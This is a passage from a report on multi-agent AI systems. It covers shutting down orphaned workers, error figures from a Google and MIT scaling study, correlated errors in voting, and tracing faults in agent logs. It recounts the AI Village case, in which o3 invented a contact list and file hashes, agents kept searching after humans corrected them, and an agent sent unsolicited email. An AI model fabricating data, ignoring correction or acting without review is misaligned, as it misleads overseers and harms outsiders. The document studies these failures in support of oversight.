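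### Stopping the workers

Reid and colleagues describe cases where someone terminates a supervisor but its workers keep running, unseen and ungoverned. In a system that only reads documents, these orphaned workers mainly waste tokens. A worker that can edit files or send messages could keep doing so after the operator thinks the system is off.

The main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that is shutting down signals its workers to stop. A supervisor that crashes may never send that signal, so Reid and colleagues also recommend time limits that end a worker automatically. They also recommend capping the number of workers, how often workers call other software and the resources they use. Caps don't stop an orphaned worker, but they limit the damage it can do.

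OpenClaw and Managed Agents have put these remedies into practice to different degrees.

| Remedy | OpenClaw | Anthropic's Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown that reaches workers | Stopping an agent also stops its workers | In the earlier 2026 documentation, an interrupt stops one thread, by default the lead agent's |
| Time limit | Optional, with no limit by default | A developer can ask for one in the instructions for a workflow |
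| Cap on numbers | By default, 5 active workers per agent and 8 running at once overall | 25 worker threads per session, not counting those in a workflow |

According to the earlier Managed Agents documentation, an interrupt that didn't name a thread stopped only the lead agent. To stop a worker, the operator had to name its thread. Managed Agents also lets developers set a spending limit, but only when creating a session. Workflows pause when the session reaches the limit and can resume if someone raises or removes it.

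Operators may also want to take away a worker's access without shutting down the whole system. Reid and colleagues argue that withdrawing a permission during a long task should interrupt the agents that rely on it. If the system checks permissions only at the start, a worker could keep using access that its principal has withdrawn.

All of these controls work best before a worker does something irreversible. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the harm nearly always remained once a worker had completed a dangerous action. Correcting the supervisor's choice was much more effective before the first action than after it.

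## Fan-out: parallel workers in the Google and MIT study

In a fan-out, no supervisor reads the workers' results and sends out more work. Only the merge step can compare one worker's result with another's.

The Google and MIT study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested both independent parallel workers and centrally coordinated ones. People mostly quote its "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for coordinated ones, which are easy to mistake for failure rates.

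### What the study compared

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four multi-agent architectures. The first version of the study, from December 2025, used four benchmarks: web research (BrowseComp-Plus), financial analysis (Finance Agent), Minecraft crafting (PlanCraft) and office tasks (WorkBench). A later revision added software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), for a total of 260 configurations.

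The study's "independent" architecture is a fan-out in which three workers run in parallel and a merge step joins their outputs end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote. The "centralized" architecture is a supervisor with three workers and up to five rounds of delegation. Anthropic's Research system fits the centralized category, even though its workers run in parallel.

In the "decentralized" architecture, three agents debate the same problem for three rounds and try to reach a consensus. No agent passes control to another, so the results shouldn't be read as evidence about swarms that work by handoff. The "hybrid" architecture adds some messages between workers to the centralized design.

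Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched because they capped total iterations, but a single agent took 7.2 reasoning turns on average, independent workers about 11 between them, and a centralized system 27.7. Some of the supervisor's advantage over the fan-out may come from taking more than twice as many turns.

The table compares each architecture's average success rate with that of a single agent. The SWE-bench figure for the supervisor follows from the study's results for individual models.

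| Benchmark | Independent (fan-out) | Centralized (supervisor) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −35% | about 0% |
| WorkBench | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | +2% | −19% |

Financial questions suit parallel work because one worker can read company filings while another looks for news about regulation. A PlanCraft task, by contrast, may need only three steps in a fixed order. In the traces, the researchers found centralized systems assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

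Terminal-Bench is the one benchmark where the fan-out beat the supervisor. With only 20 tasks per configuration, that could be chance.

### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In a January 2026 post on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Readers could easily take this to mean that a fan-out fails 17 times as often.

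That is impossible on these benchmarks. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

The revised paper separates two measures. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates:

A(task) = (1 − success rate of the multi-agent system) / (1 − success rate of the single agent)

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in execution traces. The task-level ratios below follow from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report.

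| Architecture | Success rate | Trace-level factor | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 0.463 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Decentralized | 0.477 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The fan-out failed about 18% more often than a single agent (0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.18), while the supervisor failed about as often as a single agent. The paper gives a task-level factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than its averages imply. Those averages also seem to cover only the four original benchmarks. Including the other two and weighting all six equally gives about 1.14 for the fan-out and 1.03 for the supervisor.

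The study also measured factual errors directly. They rose by 4.6% with independent workers and fell by an average of 22.7% in the architectures where agents checked each other's work. This supports the claim that checking helps, but the effect is far smaller than one would expect from the figure of 17.2.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues define it by the extra work that coordination failures cause, but they record no coordination failures among independent workers, which have nothing to coordinate. The factor also had no significant main effect on performance in the regression across all 260 configurations (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant, but not after correcting for testing many predictors at once.

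A theoretical limit gives another reason not to read 17.2 as a multiple of failures. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n workers that each do a different part of a task. Each part is wrong with probability p, and one wrong part spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

A single worker fails with probability p, so dividing the system's failure probability by p gives an amplification of at most n. If a central reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors, each part stays wrong with probability p(1 − d), and the limit falls to n(1 − d).

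Three workers can therefore multiply failures by at most three. Banu notes that the study's figures agree with the theorem about which architecture is safer but warns against using them as values in the formula. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never spoils correct work, but the critics in Barrak's pipelines sometimes did.

### Which errors a central check reduced

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. A logical contradiction is a pair of incompatible claims, or a conclusion that contradicts its own premises. Numerical drift is a calculation that is more than 5% off because rounding or conversion mistakes accumulated. Context omission means an agent ignores something established earlier, and coordination failure covers misread messages and conflicts over who does what.

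| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% |

The independent workers stayed within the baseline range on the first three types. The supervisor did best on context omission, probably because it could see the whole task and notice when a worker had left something out. It helped least with numerical errors. A figure that is 6% too high looks much like the right one, and a supervisor that doesn't redo the calculation is unlikely to question it.

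Yubin Kim, the lead author, told VentureBeat that the key difference was a "validation bottleneck" that catches errors before they reach the final output. That may well be right, but the experiment can't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because the centralized system also divided the task differently, ran for several rounds and used more turns. The study didn't include a fan-out whose merge step compared the workers' results, which would have been the natural test of the bottleneck alone.

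The study's findings are also limited by the age of its nine main models, which all date from 2025 or earlier and which newer models have since overtaken. Kim and colleagues did test three later models on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

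The supervisor beat the fan-out with all three models, but the fan-out did worse than a single agent only with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.0 Flash also ran 20 tasks on each of the two benchmarks added in the revision, but there its fan-out did worse than the single agent, scoring 60% against 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% against 60% on Terminal-Bench.

The study's most secure result is that adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Its wider predictive model is weaker, explaining about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations, down from 51% in the first version. The researchers kept the prompts identical across models, so a fan-out with prompts written for it might do better.

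Most of the systems had three workers, and none had more than nine agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested up to 128 agents and again found that existing designs gained little or got worse as they grew. It attributes this to agents reading unlimited amounts of each other's output. In a fan-out, the merge step would do all of that reading.

### The same three workers, merged in different ways

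The harm from one worker's mistake depends on what the merge needs from each worker. Suppose three workers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Three workers might be writing a report on a possible supplier, with one covering legal questions, one security and one cost. If each section has a 90% chance of being right, all three are right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The other 27.1% of reports contain at least one error. In Banu's version of this calculation, a reviewer that catches half of the errors reduces that share to 14.3%.

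Now suppose all three workers answer the same question and the merge takes a majority vote. A wrong majority needs at least two wrong workers:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the vote is wrong in at most 2.8% of runs. The rate could be lower because two mistaken workers might give different answers and leave no majority. Voting takes three workers' effort to produce one answer.

Some answers can be tested. If three workers each write a fix for a software bug, the merge step can test the fixes and keep one that passes. With perfect tests, the merge step fails only when all three workers are wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time.

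The concatenating merge in the Google and MIT study has none of these benefits. It passes on a wrong output along with the right ones, and the reader has to notice the error.

Voting also needs answers that software can match. Votes are easy to count when three workers choose from a list of options. But if each worker writes a paragraph about a supplier's security, the wording will differ even when they agree, so an agent has to judge whether the paragraphs make the same claim, which adds another possible source of error.

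### Why workers make the same mistakes

The 2.8% figure relies on errors being independent, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a separate study by researchers mostly at Cornell, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

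Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, were more alike in their mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A builder who buys models from several vendors can't assume they will catch each other's mistakes.

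Workers that run the same model are a harder case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of one model, averaged over four model families. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors, and 1 would mean that the runs always succeed or fail together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated workers are worth:

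N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two workers. At ρ = 0.68, three workers are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.4. Adding more workers never raises the total above 1/0.68, or about 1.5. In the prediction-market study, a group of ten agents on one model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than an agent working alone, which answered 70.2% correctly.

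A simple model shows how this affects the three workers. In 68% of runs they all have the same outcome, right or wrong, and in the other 32% they err independently. Each worker is still wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation between any two workers' errors is 0.68. The table assumes that wrong workers give the same wrong answer.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
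| At least one worker wrong | 27.1% | 15.5% |
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| Workers disagree | 27.0% | 8.6% |

The vote is now wrong in 7.7% of runs, so three workers are only slightly better than one. But correlation helps the supplier report, which needs every section to be right, because the errors are concentrated in fewer reports.

The last two rows matter for oversight because a company might send only the disagreements to a human reviewer. With independent errors and a perfect reviewer, this would leave 0.1% of answers wrong. With correlated errors, 6.8% would still be wrong, and the reviewer would not see them because all three workers agreed.

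The same problem has appeared in real votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided only about two votes' worth of independent information, and no way of weighting the nine models could raise that to three.

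These results come mainly from tests with a few fixed options, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong answer. Open-ended problems have more possible wrong answers. If two of five workers find the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that voting can then succeed even when each worker is right less than half the time.

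Researchers also disagree about how much of the agreement comes from similarity between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that some questions are simply hard, so models would fail together on them even without any deeper similarity. This matters for judging whether AI models have become too alike, but a shared mistake can make a vote go wrong whatever the reason for the mistake.

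Mixing models is an uncertain remedy. Kim and colleagues tested teams that combined stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus, but they didn't test mixed fan-outs. Mixed debates scored two percentage points higher on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower.

### What the merge step should check

A builder could replace the vote with an agent that reads all the answers and picks the best, but that agent may make the same mistakes as the workers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

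*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that majority votes among three models from different vendors often suppressed a correct minority answer, and describes a small classifier trained to decide when to overturn the vote. The classifier is not a language model and uses patterns in the agents' behaviour during their debate, so it shouldn't inherit their misunderstandings of the question. However, fan-out workers don't debate, so they don't produce the patterns it needs.

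Checking against outside evidence seems safer than relying on the workers' agreement. A merge step could, for example, open the supplier's certificate, recalculate a total or run a test. The pipeline experiments also support this, since checks against reference figures caught most planted errors.

### Who answers for a merged answer

A fan-out is easy to investigate up to the merge. The workers exchange no messages, so each worker's trace should contain everything it received and did. An investigator can read one branch without the others, or rerun it to see whether the mistake recurs. All the branches start from one dispatcher, which is a convenient place to record who requested the work.

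The merge can destroy that clarity. Suppose the security worker finds that the supplier's certificate is valid until March, and the cost worker finds a price of $40,000 without support. The merge agent writes that the supplier is certified and costs $40,000. Both workers were right, but the merge agent dropped the conditions. If the report doesn't link each claim to a worker and a source, an investigator has to search every branch to establish that the error arose in the merge.

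Concatenation avoids this problem because it leaves each worker's output intact. So the fan-out in the Google and MIT study, which had the lowest success rate of the five architectures, would have been among the easiest to attribute. Combining the results into one text lets a merge agent resolve contradictions, but it also mixes the workers' contributions. To resolve contradictions and keep attribution possible, the merge agent has to record the source of each claim as it rewrites. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* shows that such tracing is possible in a system with a shared store. That paper identifies correct answers that drew on a message naming a document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened.

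Voting creates a different difficulty, because sometimes no single worker's error is decisive. If two of three workers are wrong, correcting either would change the majority, so an investigator can point to a decisive error. If all three are wrong, correcting one still leaves a wrong majority of two. With correlation as high as in the example above, all three workers would be wrong in nearly nine in ten wrong majorities.

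An investigator would then do better to ask why the system treated three matching answers as confirmation. Whoever chose to run three copies of one model and release unanimous answers without review should be accountable for that decision. A log of the votes would show that the workers agreed, but to judge whether their agreement was evidence that the answer was correct, an investigator would also need to know which model each worker ran and whether they had all read the same source.

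A check at the merge covers only what the workers submit for merging. If the cost worker emails the supplier to accept a price, the deal may be done before anyone compares the three sections. The builder can limit the workers to reading and drafting until the merge is complete, or require approval inside the branch for any action that others will see.

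## Swarm: the AI Village and the contact list that did not exist

Agents in a swarm can be in contact throughout a run, with no supervisor to check what they tell each other. They can therefore mislead each other, which workers in a fan-out can't do because they have no contact before the merge. In June 2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up.

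AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village. It gives each agent a computer, internet access, an email account, a memory that lasts between sessions and a place in a group chat. In mid-2025 the agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and none of them was in charge. They ran for two hours each weekday, and the public could write in the chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

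### From an invention to a four-day search

While looking for a venue, o3 invented a budget and a phone. It then invented a 93-person mailing list "for no apparent reason", according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. This was probably an instance of a habit Tekofsky describes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, in which o3 filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and then forgot that the data was fake.

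o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The name suggests that someone had exported 93 records from somewhere. All four agents then tried to recover the contents. People repeatedly told them that the list had never existed, but the search went on.

The agents also produced new material that looked like evidence. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline page summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain mistakes, describes o3 reporting SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist can't have one. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet did something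 similar and included three venues. An investigator arriving then might have found a real mailing list and concluded that the original had existed too.

| Step | Who made the mistake | Who could have stopped it | Where to look in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mentions the list | o3 | Any agent that asked where the names came from | The first mention in the chat, and o3's reasoning just before it |
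| An empty file appears | Sonnet, following o3's request | Sonnet, by replying that it had found no list | The request in the chat, and the file's creation in the shared drive |
| The search begins | All four agents | Any agent that asked who had made the file and from what | Each agent's own session, since opening a file leaves nothing in the chat |
| People correct the agents | All four agents, by carrying on | AI Digest, by ordering an end to the search | The corrections in the chat, and the notes in each agent's memory |
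| Agents rebuild the list | Opus, Sonnet and o3 | Any agent that compared the new entries with the original claim | The mailboxes and files that supplied the addresses |

Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, which fits Tekofsky's estimate that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list. AI Digest should answer for that time because it chose the agents and the tools and knew the risk. Earlier in the project, one of its staff had told a newly added agent, o4-mini, to stop making things up because this would confuse the other agents. AI Digest removed o3 only at the end of November, after months of similar inventions. Keeping an unreliable agent is defensible in an experiment meant to show how agents fail, but would be much harder to defend in a company's live system.

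AI Digest writes that the search for the contact list ended when the agents recognised that it had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in. AI Digest's own pages also differ on when the search began. In the recap, o3 invented the list after the agents had settled on a park for the event, but in the timeline they were searching for it a week before that. So even with public records, an investigator can't rely on the published summaries for something as basic as the order of events.

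### Why the corrections didn't work

The agents could follow human instructions. When AI Digest told them to stop looking for venues and pick a park, o3 chose one immediately. Telling them that the list didn't exist was less effective, perhaps because the correction contradicted what they had already written in their memories. The agents may also have given more weight to AI Digest than to visitors in the chat.

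The AI Village blog describes a 2026 set-up in which the software prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember. The agent then starts a new session with those notes and rewrites them when they become too long. The 2025 set-up may have differed in detail, but those agents also wrote invented facts into their memories.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often check a claim against its log of actions within a session, but that after enough summaries, only the conclusion of such notes is left. A note that o3 had mentioned a list nobody could find might become one saying that the team has a list of 93 people. Short handoffs in pipelines lost conditions in the same way.

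The agents also agreed to almost every request. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile covering the model's whole stay, reports that other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. o3 itself agreed to all 51 requests it received, which suggests that the other agents were not just deferring to o3. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports that Sonnet agreed to 99% of 116 requests from other agents. When agents agree this often, their agreement is almost no evidence that a request makes sense.

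o3 did give instructions more often than it received them, so the group had an informal hierarchy even though nobody had appointed a leader. An investigator would have to find it in the pattern of requests, because it wouldn't appear in the system's design.

### When no single step is decisive

Reid and colleagues give three reasons an investigator may fail to find the cause of an outcome. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify. Better record-keeping helps with both, but not with the third, diffuse causation, because there is no decisive step to find.

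The contact list is only partly an example, because the false claim came from o3, and without it there would have been nothing to search for. But the false claim alone didn't cause the loss of eight hours. If Sonnet had accepted the correction on the second day, the other three agents would probably have kept searching and might have persuaded Sonnet to rejoin them. Once all four had recorded the list in their memories, correcting any one of them might not have ended the search, so the group as a whole caused most of the lost time.

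A swarm can also go wrong without any agent making a false statement. Suppose four agents are planning an evening reading for adults. One finds a free library room that closes at 5:30. Another moves the event to the afternoon so that it fits. A third shortens the reading because the slot is now only an hour, and the fourth sees a short afternoon event at a library and advertises it to families. The organiser ends up with an hour-long event for children, although each agent responded sensibly to what it found. Reversing any of the first three choices might have prevented this, so asking what would have changed the outcome doesn't single out one of them.

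Reid and colleagues call this kind of gradual movement shared-understanding drift, and recommend checking the work against the original task as it proceeds. In the library example, someone who compared the plan with the organiser's request after the second change could have easily corrected the plan without deciding which agent was at fault.

No one knows how often groups of agents get stuck like this. Reid and colleagues note that current tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer from its peers, but not how firmly it then resists correction. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, because each model had only one instance with one set of memories, and another run might have gone differently. Tekofsky also found that models from late 2025 invented less than those from the spring.

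### Influence through a shared workspace

In a shared workspace, one agent can influence what another does by leaving a file for it to find. A message log doesn't record this influence, so an investigator who had only the chat might think that the two agents had reached the same conclusion independently. To connect them, the investigator needs to know who wrote the file, who later opened it and what they did next. A log that records changes to files but not who read them provides only the first of these.

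Reid and colleagues see the contact list mainly as a case of this kind. In their reading, every agent that found the empty file took it as proof that the list existed, and the belief spread without any messages. Conversation plays a larger part in AI Digest's accounts. o3 asked Sonnet about the list directly, and Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement". Both routes probably mattered. A label showing that Sonnet had created the file without a source might have stopped an agent that trusted the file, but not one that simply believed o3.

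Not everything in the workspace spread. Gemini emailed artwork for the story to all the other agents, and they ignored it. AI Digest is still trying to work out why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. Until someone can explain this, it will be hard to predict which mistakes in a shared workspace are dangerous.

Inventions are easier to trace when agents communicate only by message. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), simulated agents on a field began to mention features they had invented, and these inventions spread through whole clusters of agents. In the message logs, "cave" first appears in a message from agent 2 at step 4, and "treasure" in one from agent 0 at step 10.

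The Village's records are unusually open, and outsiders have used them to investigate an agent's actions. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 sent Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, an unsolicited thank-you email that made him furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, describes downloading the data behind the Village's replay page and using a coding agent to find the relevant entries. Four of them, spread over six minutes, cover the steps from finding Pike's address to sending the email.

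The log showed what the agent had done, but people still disagreed about whom to blame. The email named Claude Opus 4.5 as its author, and some readers were angry with Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Sage had given the agents email accounts and the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Willison objected mainly that Sage let them email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, responded that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and probably should have done so sooner.

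Tracing one agent's email is much simpler than tracing a belief through four memories and a shared drive. Binksmith's 2026 guide, *How the AI Village works*, offers researchers more than a year of the Village's records. If the records cover June 2025, someone could now check which agents opened Sonnet's file and which had already accepted the list because of the chat.

### Peers that hand over control

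In the other kind of swarm, one agent works at a time and chooses its successor by calling a tool. Strands Agents' *Lesson 12* uses the example of a payment service that returns errors for a quarter of requests. A triage agent first assesses the problem, then hands it to a specialist in logs, performance metrics or recent deployments. That specialist can hand it on again. The toolkit supplies the handoff tool and each agent's prompt describes when to use it, but the model decides whether to hand off and to which agent.

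The agents could pass the problem around indefinitely, so the toolkit lets builders set limits.

| Limit | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| Handoffs in the whole run | 10 |
| Agent turns in the whole run | 10 |
| Time for the whole run | 300 seconds |
| Time for one agent's turn | 120 seconds |
| Repeated handoffs | A window of 6, with a minimum of 2 different agents |

The last setting is meant to catch loops between the same few agents. Judging by the names of its two parts, it stops a run if the last six turns involve fewer than two agents. Two agents passing the problem back and forth would then meet the minimum, so a builder would have to raise it to three to catch them. Even without that change, the overall caps would end the loop a little later.

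These limits cap the resources agents use, but none tests whether the diagnosis is right. A time limit would have saved the Village some of its eight hours, but the false list would still have been in the agents' memories the next day.

LlamaIndex, another framework for building agents, lets the builder specify which other agents each agent can hand control to. In its example, the researcher can hand over only to the writer, the writer to the reviewer or back to the researcher, and the reviewer only to the writer. This leaves four of the six possible handoffs, so an investigator has fewer paths to consider. The active agent can also return control to the user, which gives a person a chance to intervene at a time the agent chooses.

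The trace of such a run can be as easy to follow as a pipeline's, although the order emerges during the run. It might show that triage handed over to the log analyst, who handed over to the deployment reviewer, with the time and reason for each transfer. But no agent is responsible for the task from start to finish. If the deployment reviewer blamed a recent software update while the log analyst's evidence pointed to the database, the log analyst would already have finished and couldn't object.

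LlamaIndex's example has a similar gap. The run ends when any agent returns a final answer, and nothing in the sample code makes the writer agent wait for the reviewer agent. The shared data initially contains the words "Review required", but the writer could ignore them. A builder who needs the review could use ordinary code to check for it before releasing the report.

### What swarms do well

Builders accept these problems because in some work, such as debugging, each step depends on what the last one found. Engineers investigating an outage often don't know whether they need the logs or the deployment history until they have looked at something else. A pipeline can't adapt to that, and a supervisor can only if every finding goes back through it. A swarm lets the specialist who has just seen the evidence choose who should look next. Strands recommends swarms for open-ended research for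 the same reason.

A swarm of peers can also keep working through changes that would stop a supervised system. During the story project, AI Digest replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, then o4-mini with Opus three days later, and the other agents carried on. This advantage is weaker when peers pass control to one another, because the run then depends on whichever agent is active, while agents that share a workspace depend on the workspace.

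The Village's agents did hold their event on June 18. Twenty-three people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco, heard the story and voted on what should happen next, and Opus corrected the text while they were there. Sharing information also helped in a later gaming contest, where agents copied each other's choice of game and scored more than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without a shared chat, the agents stuck with the first game they tried.

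But the event depended on a lot of human help, including a volunteer who read out the slides. AI Digest has run a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. For those goals, a builder would have had little reason to use a swarm, which makes attribution harder.

### Cursor's agents of equal status

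Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a swarm on large software projects and abandoned it. Its engineers expected a fixed plan to be too rigid, so they gave the agents equal status and a shared file. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 company post, that each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task.

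Agents held the lock for too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then removed the locks and let any agent write to the file unless it had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none saw a feature through from start to finish.

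An investigator would struggle to find an error in a run like that, because each small change might be correct and the failure was that no agent took on the hard task. A trace records actions, so it can't show which agent should have taken that task unless the system had assigned it to one.

Cursor's next design did assign it. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start further planners for specific areas. Workers complete the tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin calls this a pipeline, but it is closer to a supervisor pattern because the planners choose the tasks during the run. Hundreds of agents using this design wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), the research had led to a product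 for paying customers by February.

Lin gives no measurements comparing the designs on the same task. He also writes that the model and especially the prompts made a large difference, so equal-status agents might have done better with better prompts. Still, Cursor had good reason to make the simpler arrangement work, and its account of agents avoiding hard tasks is specific enough to take seriously.

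The new design kept some peer coordination. Cursor had added an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes, then dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Hundreds of workers now push their changes to the same branch and settle conflicts themselves. The planners' tasks can show which worker was supposed to write each part, but if one worker resolves a conflict by overwriting another's correct code, an investigator will have to find that in the branch's history.

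## Finding the failing agent from logs: Who&When and TraceElephant

Searching a branch's history or a run's log by hand is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues hired three experts to mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. Each expert needed about 31 minutes for a log of about 33 steps and 14 minutes for one of about 8. A company with thousands of runs a day can't review its failures at that pace, so researchers have tried to get language models to identify the agent and the step at fault from the log of a failed run. They call this task automated failure attribution.

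The main tests of failure attribution are Who&When (2025) and TraceElephant (April 2026), two collections of failed runs in which experts labelled the agent and step at fault. On both, models find the right agent more often than the right step. Part of the difficulty is that the two collections define the right step differently.

### The decisive error and the counterfactual test

Who&When looks for the decisive error. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it by an imagined experiment. Take a failed run and choose a step t. Replace the agent's action at that step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system carry on from there. Let Z be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Step t is a decisive error if

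Z(original run) = 0 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 1

Several steps may pass this test, so the definition takes the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(run with step t corrected) = 1 }

The agent at fault is the one that acted at step t*.

The test is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different. It excludes mistakes that did no lasting harm, such as a failed search that the agent retried successfully. It also excludes a wrong final answer that only repeats an earlier error, since the test selects the earlier step.

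The formula doesn't require the original action to have been wrong, and a planner could rescue almost any run at step 1 by warning of every later mistake in its plan. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to count only the repair of a real mistake as a "correction". Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a rerun might succeed by luck or fail for a new reason. A strict test would repeat the run many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

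Who&When's experts read each log and judged what a correction would have done, without running that experiment, so the benchmark's labels are informed opinions. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) followed the same practice, but they also saw a model's suggestions before deciding. This may have biased their labels towards errors that models find easily.

### When a verifier should have caught the mistake

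*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper behind TraceElephant, looks instead for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Taken literally, this rule would often point to the end of a run, because some later agent might always notice the mistake by chance. The paper therefore counts a mistake as recoverable only while a later verifier or orchestrator has the explicit job of catching it. If that agent misses it, the miss is the failure step.

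The two rules can select different agents. In this hypothetical run, a user asks when the last ferry leaves on Sunday, and the right answer is 17:10.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for Sunday's last departure |
| 2 | Researcher | Reads the weekday timetable and reports 18:40 |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts an answer with 18:40 |
| 4 | Verifier | Has instructions to check every time against the timetable, but approves the draft without opening it |
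| 5 | Writer | Sends the answer |

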